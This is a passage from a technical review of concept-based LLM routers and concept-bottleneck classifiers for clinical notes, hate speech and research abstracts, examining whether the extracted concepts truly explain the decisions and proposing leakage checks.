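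Song and colleagues compare this difficulty with human judgement, but they show only two mathematics problems. One has an official level of 2 and a fitted difficulty of −0.117, and the other has a level of 4 and a fitted difficulty of −0.047. The order is correct, but two random numbers would be in the correct order half the time. The router sent 80% of the hardest queries to one model and 99% of the easiest to another, so its explanations depend heavily on the difficulty values being meaningful.

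IRT-Router was more accurate than GPT-4o alone (80.67% against 77.53%) at about a thirtieth of the cost. It did less well when Lu and colleagues tested routers under common conditions in *The Routing Plateau*, averaging 72.37% accuracy against 76.95% for the method that copies from similar queries.

| Router | Decides from | Do the models' results enter the description of the query? | Tested on datasets outside its training data? |
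|---|---|---|---|
| Routesplain | Named concepts and complexity | Yes, through complexity | No |
| RegexRoute | Counts of text patterns | No | No, apart from reworded queries |
| TagRouter | Free-form tags | No, only the score of each tag | Yes, two |
| IRT-Router | Fitted difficulty and abilities | Yes, through the fitted values | Yes, four |

### Checks that would settle a router's claim

Three checks would show how far a router's stated concepts deserve to count as its reasons, and none of them requires a new method.

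The easiest test is to round the predicted concepts. Štorek and colleagues do not say whether Routesplain rounds its yes-or-no concepts before choosing a model. If it doesn't, rounding them would show whether the choice depends on the decimals. Rounding should make little difference, because the label predictor learned from exact zeros and ones and the encoder is usually right. A large drop in performance would need an explanation, although it wouldn't prove leakage. The complexity values are not yes-or-no, but developers could reduce them to low, medium and high. If the router works equally well with three levels, users can see all the information it uses to choose a model.

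Difficulty needs a measure that doesn't come from the candidate models. People could rate a few hundred queries, or researchers could record how long programmers take to solve them. A simpler option is to split the 16 models into two sets of eight, compute complexity from one set's failures, and route only among the other set. If true complexity values still raise accuracy by about four points, queries have a general difficulty worth predicting. If the gain mostly disappears, it came from including the candidates' own failures in the complexity values. Users still couldn't learn why a query is hard from other models' failure rates, so human ratings remain the better test of the explanation. For IRT-Router, the comparison with human ratings would be easy because the mathematics benchmark gives an official level for every problem, not just the two in the paper.

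Researchers can check whether concepts merely identify datasets by training a router on all sources but one and testing it on the one left out. TagRouter and IRT-Router have come closest to this. On two public datasets, TagRouter did better without further tuning than routers tuned on those datasets. IRT-Router was 87.12% accurate on four new datasets, compared with 84.90% for GPT-4o. However, each of the four closely resembles a dataset in the training data. For example, IRT-Router was trained on competition mathematics and tested on school mathematics, and its training and test data included different sets of Python exercises.

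It would also help to compare concept routers with a simple baseline that looks up each query's dataset and always uses the model that did best on that dataset in training. The main comparisons for Routesplain and RegexRoute don't include this baseline. If a concept router can't beat it, the concepts may do no more than identify each query's dataset. If the router does beat it, the concepts must also help to choose between models within a dataset.

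Testing Routesplain for shortcuts requires data in which languages and tasks vary independently, such as BigCodeBench problems translated into Rust and Java. Leaving out MultiPL-E isn't enough, because the router would then have no examples of any programming language except Python, and a poor result on Rust would not show whether it relies on shortcuts. The researchers say that no suitable benchmark with runnable tests existed when they wrote. A few hundred translated problems would be enough to check whether the models the router prefers for the concept "Rust" are still the best choice for queries that are not MultiPL-E exercises.

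## Decisions on clinical notes and hate speech from extracted features

Researchers have also used extracted concepts to make decisions about clinical notes and online posts, where a wrong reason can mislead a doctor or get someone's comment removed. The bottleneck condition is again easy to satisfy, but it is harder to show that a language model's answer to "does the patient use drugs?" depends only on drug use.

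### Searching for concepts in hospital notes

Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, use a language model to search for concepts instead of fixing the list in advance. The language model first extracts short phrases from each note, such as "chronic kidney disease". It then turns the phrases that best predict the outcome into a starting list of questions. The method revises this list one question at a time:

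1. It drops one question and sets aside some of the patients, for example half.
2. Using the other patients, it finds the phrases that add most to the remaining questions. The language model reads these phrases and proposes replacements.
3. The language model answers the proposed questions for every note.
4. The method checks how well the old and new lists predict the outcomes of the patients it set aside, and accepts or rejects the replacement.

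With a single candidate, the rule for the last step is

probability of accepting = min(1, p(held-out outcomes | new list) / p(held-out outcomes | old list))

The method always accepts a better list and sometimes accepts a slightly worse one. If the new list raises the average loss on 500 held-out patients by 0.004 nats, the ratio is e⁻², so the method accepts it 14% of the time. The final prediction averages over the lists visited, and the share of those lists that contain a concept is an estimate of the probability that the concept belongs.

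Feng and colleagues prove that, with enough data and under certain assumptions, the search converges to the lists that predict best, even if the language model makes poor proposals. But as with Text Bottleneck Models, the search can favour a question because its answers leak. For example, the language model might answer a question about "uncontrolled diabetes" from a general impression of how ill the patient is.

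A test of the search against a known solution used real hospital notes with artificial outcomes generated from five facts about each patient: alcohol use, smoking, drug use, unemployment and retirement. With 400 notes, the method predicted the outcomes as well as a model given the five true concepts. This is good evidence that the search can find the right questions, but it doesn't show that the answers for individual patients are right.

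Feng and colleagues then added four concepts from clinical notes to a hospital's existing model for predicting which heart failure patients would be readmitted. They trained the new model on 1,000 patients and tested it on 500 others. The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.64, which they call a substantial improvement, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.58 to 0.70, so the evidence for any improvement is weak. The new model also receives the old model's risk score, which is a visible side channel.

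Four clinicians rated how predictive the concepts seemed, from 1 (low) to 3 (high). The new concepts averaged 2.5, and those from the other methods averaged 2.1 or less. The clinicians noted that some concepts suggested changes the hospital could make, such as ensuring that follow-up appointments were scheduled. However, they rated only the questions and did not assess the answers. One of the most frequently selected concepts, "complex medical history", is so broad that a "yes" could reflect almost anything that makes a patient look ill.

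The answers are mostly yes or no, but the language model can output a probability when the answer is uncertain. Feng and colleagues avoid joint training to limit leakage from these probabilities, but joint training is only one cause of leakage.

### When the note already states the diagnosis

An earlier study, *CHiLL* (McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues, 2023), checked the answers themselves. It used Flan-T5, an older open language model, to answer questions written by a radiologist on the team, who also labelled 50 chest x-ray reports by hand for 105 features. The answers agreed with these labels fairly well, though far from perfectly. They agreed less well with the diagnosis codes in hospital records, which are themselves unreliable. Fifty reports are too few to assess rare findings.

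Replacing soft values with yes-or-no answers lowered the AUC by 0.023 to 0.088, depending on the task. McInerney and colleagues retrained the label predictor on the yes-or-no answers, so unfamiliar input values can't explain the drop. They attribute it to the loss of useful information about uncertainty, but losing leaked information or using a badly placed cut-off could also lower the AUC.

Despite their errors, the extracted features predicted readmission and in-hospital death about as well as the recorded diagnosis codes, or better. This could be a sign of leakage, but it could also mean that the notes contain diagnoses that the codes miss.

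The labels in the x-ray task come from a program that reads the same reports as the language model, and McInerney and colleagues noticed that these reports often state the label outright. Suppose a report mentions "mild pulmonary oedema" (fluid in the lungs) but does not mention Kerley B lines, thin lines on an x-ray that such fluid can cause. When asked whether the lines are present, the language model might say yes because they often accompany oedema. The classifier would then predict oedema and give Kerley B lines as a reason. A doctor would think someone had seen the lines, when the prediction only repeated the diagnosis in the report. The model could also fail on notes written before anyone had made the diagnosis. Developers can check for this by deleting the sentence that states the diagnosis and asking the question again.

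Some of the questions also restate a label. One asks whether the patient has an enlarged heart, which is what the label "cardiomegaly" means. McInerney and colleagues excluded two other labels because they matched questions exactly. They also warn that asking "Is the patient at risk of death?" does little to explain a prediction of death, and they recommend questions whose answers a reader can verify in the record.

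Readable features helped a radiologist find a labelling error. The classifier predicted oedema for a report that the labelling program had marked as negative. The radiologist looked at the features behind the prediction, reread the report and concluded that the classifier was right.

### Describing hate speech with adjectives

Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models*, use adjectives as concepts. They ask a language model whether each adjective on a long list, such as "sexist" or "respectful", describes a post. The concept value is the probability that the answer begins with "yes", summed over different spellings of the word. A small neural network then classifies the post as hate speech, counter speech (a reply that opposes hate) or another category, depending on the dataset.

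Across five datasets, the average macro-F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for each class) was 0.685, compared with 0.713 for the best fine-tuned language model. Adding a side channel with ordinary text embeddings raised the average only to 0.696. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues conclude that the adjectives capture most of the useful information, but that doesn't hold for the dataset with seven types of counter speech, where the side channel raised the score from 0.630 to 0.714.

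The meaning condition clearly failed in one of their examples. The language model was asked to describe only a comment, but it was also shown the post the comment replied to. The comment was a crude insult that didn't mention gender, yet "sexist" and "gender discriminatory" were among its ten most relevant adjectives because they described the earlier post. The researchers suggest this could be useful for classifying whole conversations, but it would be a serious mistake when a moderator is judging one person's comment.

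The list also includes "offensive", "hateful" and "toxic", which nearly restate the labels. When the researchers shuffled the values of one adjective at a time across a set of German posts, the macro-F1 usually changed little. The exception was shuffling "insulting", which lowered it by 0.037 in detecting offensive posts. Many adjectives overlap in meaning, so correcting just one would probably rarely change a decision.

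The explanations rank adjectives by their scaled values, but another non-linear layer then combines those values. An adjective near the top of the list may therefore have had little effect on the decision, or may even have counted against it.

GPT-4o wrote an alternative list that covered only 24% of the experts' adjectives, even counting synonyms. Performance barely changed on the German posts (0.778 against 0.781) and fell slightly on YouTube comments (0.720 against 0.739). Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues interpret this as robustness, but it would also be expected if the soft value for almost any adjective reflected the general tone of a post. Repeating the test with adjectives unrelated to speech would help distinguish these explanations.

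Fifteen colleagues also rated the adjectives shown for individual predictions. They judged 42% relevant, 30% possibly relevant and 28% irrelevant. They could see the predicted class, so their ratings measure how plausible the explanations were, not how faithful.

### A grammar score that predicts expert grades

Among these text studies, the clearest hint of task leakage comes from one on research articles. In *LLM-based feature generation from text for interpretable machine learning*, Balek, Sýkora and colleagues (2024) asked a language model whether each of 2,000 abstracts contained grammatical errors. Its answers correlated at 0.218 with experts' grades for the articles, where a higher number means a worse grade. An ordinary grammar checker's results correlated at −0.004 with the grades and at only 0.141 with the language model's answers.

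Balek and colleagues conclude that the language model's feature captures something relevant to the grade. They are probably right, but what it captures may not be grammar. If the grammar checker were always right, the difference between its results and the model's feature would be task leakage by the definition used earlier, perhaps because the model gives lower grammar scores to abstracts that seem weak overall. But the checker also makes mistakes, especially with technical language, so a human proofreader would have to settle the question.

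The difference matters because the researchers use the features to advise authors. One of their rules predicts that correcting the grammar and making the work replicable would move about 11% of the articles from a bad grade to a good one. If "grammar" partly measures overall quality, correcting the grammar won't have the predicted effect.

A feature can also fail to match its name without predicting the label any better. The language model's "accessibility" score disagreed with a standard readability formula and correlated more weakly with the grades (−0.06, against −0.199 for the formula).

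When a language model also chose the features, its instructions allowed it to include values that matched the label. For food recall reports, it proposed predicting the hazard category from a feature called "hazard_type", which nearly restates the label.

Balek and colleagues also tested sentences from a white supremacist forum. A classifier using the extracted features found 54% of the hateful sentences, compared with 14% for one based on word counts. But its overall accuracy was 65%, compared with 87% for the word-count classifier, so it must have wrongly flagged many more harmless sentences. In a survey, 41 people rated the relevance of 100 proposed features across the five datasets, and 77 features averaged at least 3 out of 5. These ratings again don't measure whether the feature values were right.

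None of the four studies includes a leakage score in its main results. The table shows how they addressed the two conditions:

| Study | Bottleneck condition | Evidence on the meaning condition |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | By design, but the hospital model also receives a risk score | Search recovered known concepts; clinicians rated relevance |
| McInerney and colleagues | By design | Values compared with diagnosis codes and a radiologist's labels |
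| Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues | By design, except in the version with text embeddings | Users rated relevance |
| Balek and colleagues | By design, except in versions with word counts | Two features compared with automatic tools; users rated relevance |

### Whether people catch more mistakes when they see concepts

Developers often argue that a person can inspect the concepts and overrule a bad decision. The phishing experiment described at the start gave this some support, because people who saw the concepts did better on emails that the model got wrong. Bogani and colleagues found less support in their second experiment, where people distinguished two species of sparrow. Participants were right 73% of the time without help, 79% when they saw only the model's verdict, 82% when they also saw its concepts and 83% when they could edit them. The differences between the last three groups were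 not significant, and neither were the differences on photographs that the model got wrong.

About a third of the participants who could edit concepts never changed one in either experiment. Participants changed only 22% of the wrong concept values for emails and 33% for birds, although there were six concepts to check. They also changed 9% of the correct values for emails and 5% for birds.

People who edited the bird concepts reached 86% accuracy, significantly better than the group that saw only the verdict. They may have been more motivated, but Bogani and colleagues point out that excluding people who never edited made no such difference for emails. Concepts seem to help only when people can identify them easily, so they may help less with hate speech, where people may disagree about whether a comment is "condescending".

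*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) describes one study with 12 dermatology experts and another with 104 lay people who played blackjack with advice from a model. Seeing concepts brought people's decisions closer to the model's but did not significantly improve their accuracy. Editing concepts often increased people's trust in the model, which was sometimes misplaced. The groups were small, with 13 people in each blackjack group, so the studies could have missed a modest benefit.

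These experiments tested whether concepts help people, but they did not test whether people can detect leakage. Leakage would have been difficult to detect in the interface that Bogani and colleagues used, because it showed each concept only as detected or not detected, while the label predictor received a value between −1 and 1. Participants could see that the model had detected "time pressure" in an email, but not whether the score was 0.1 or 0.9.
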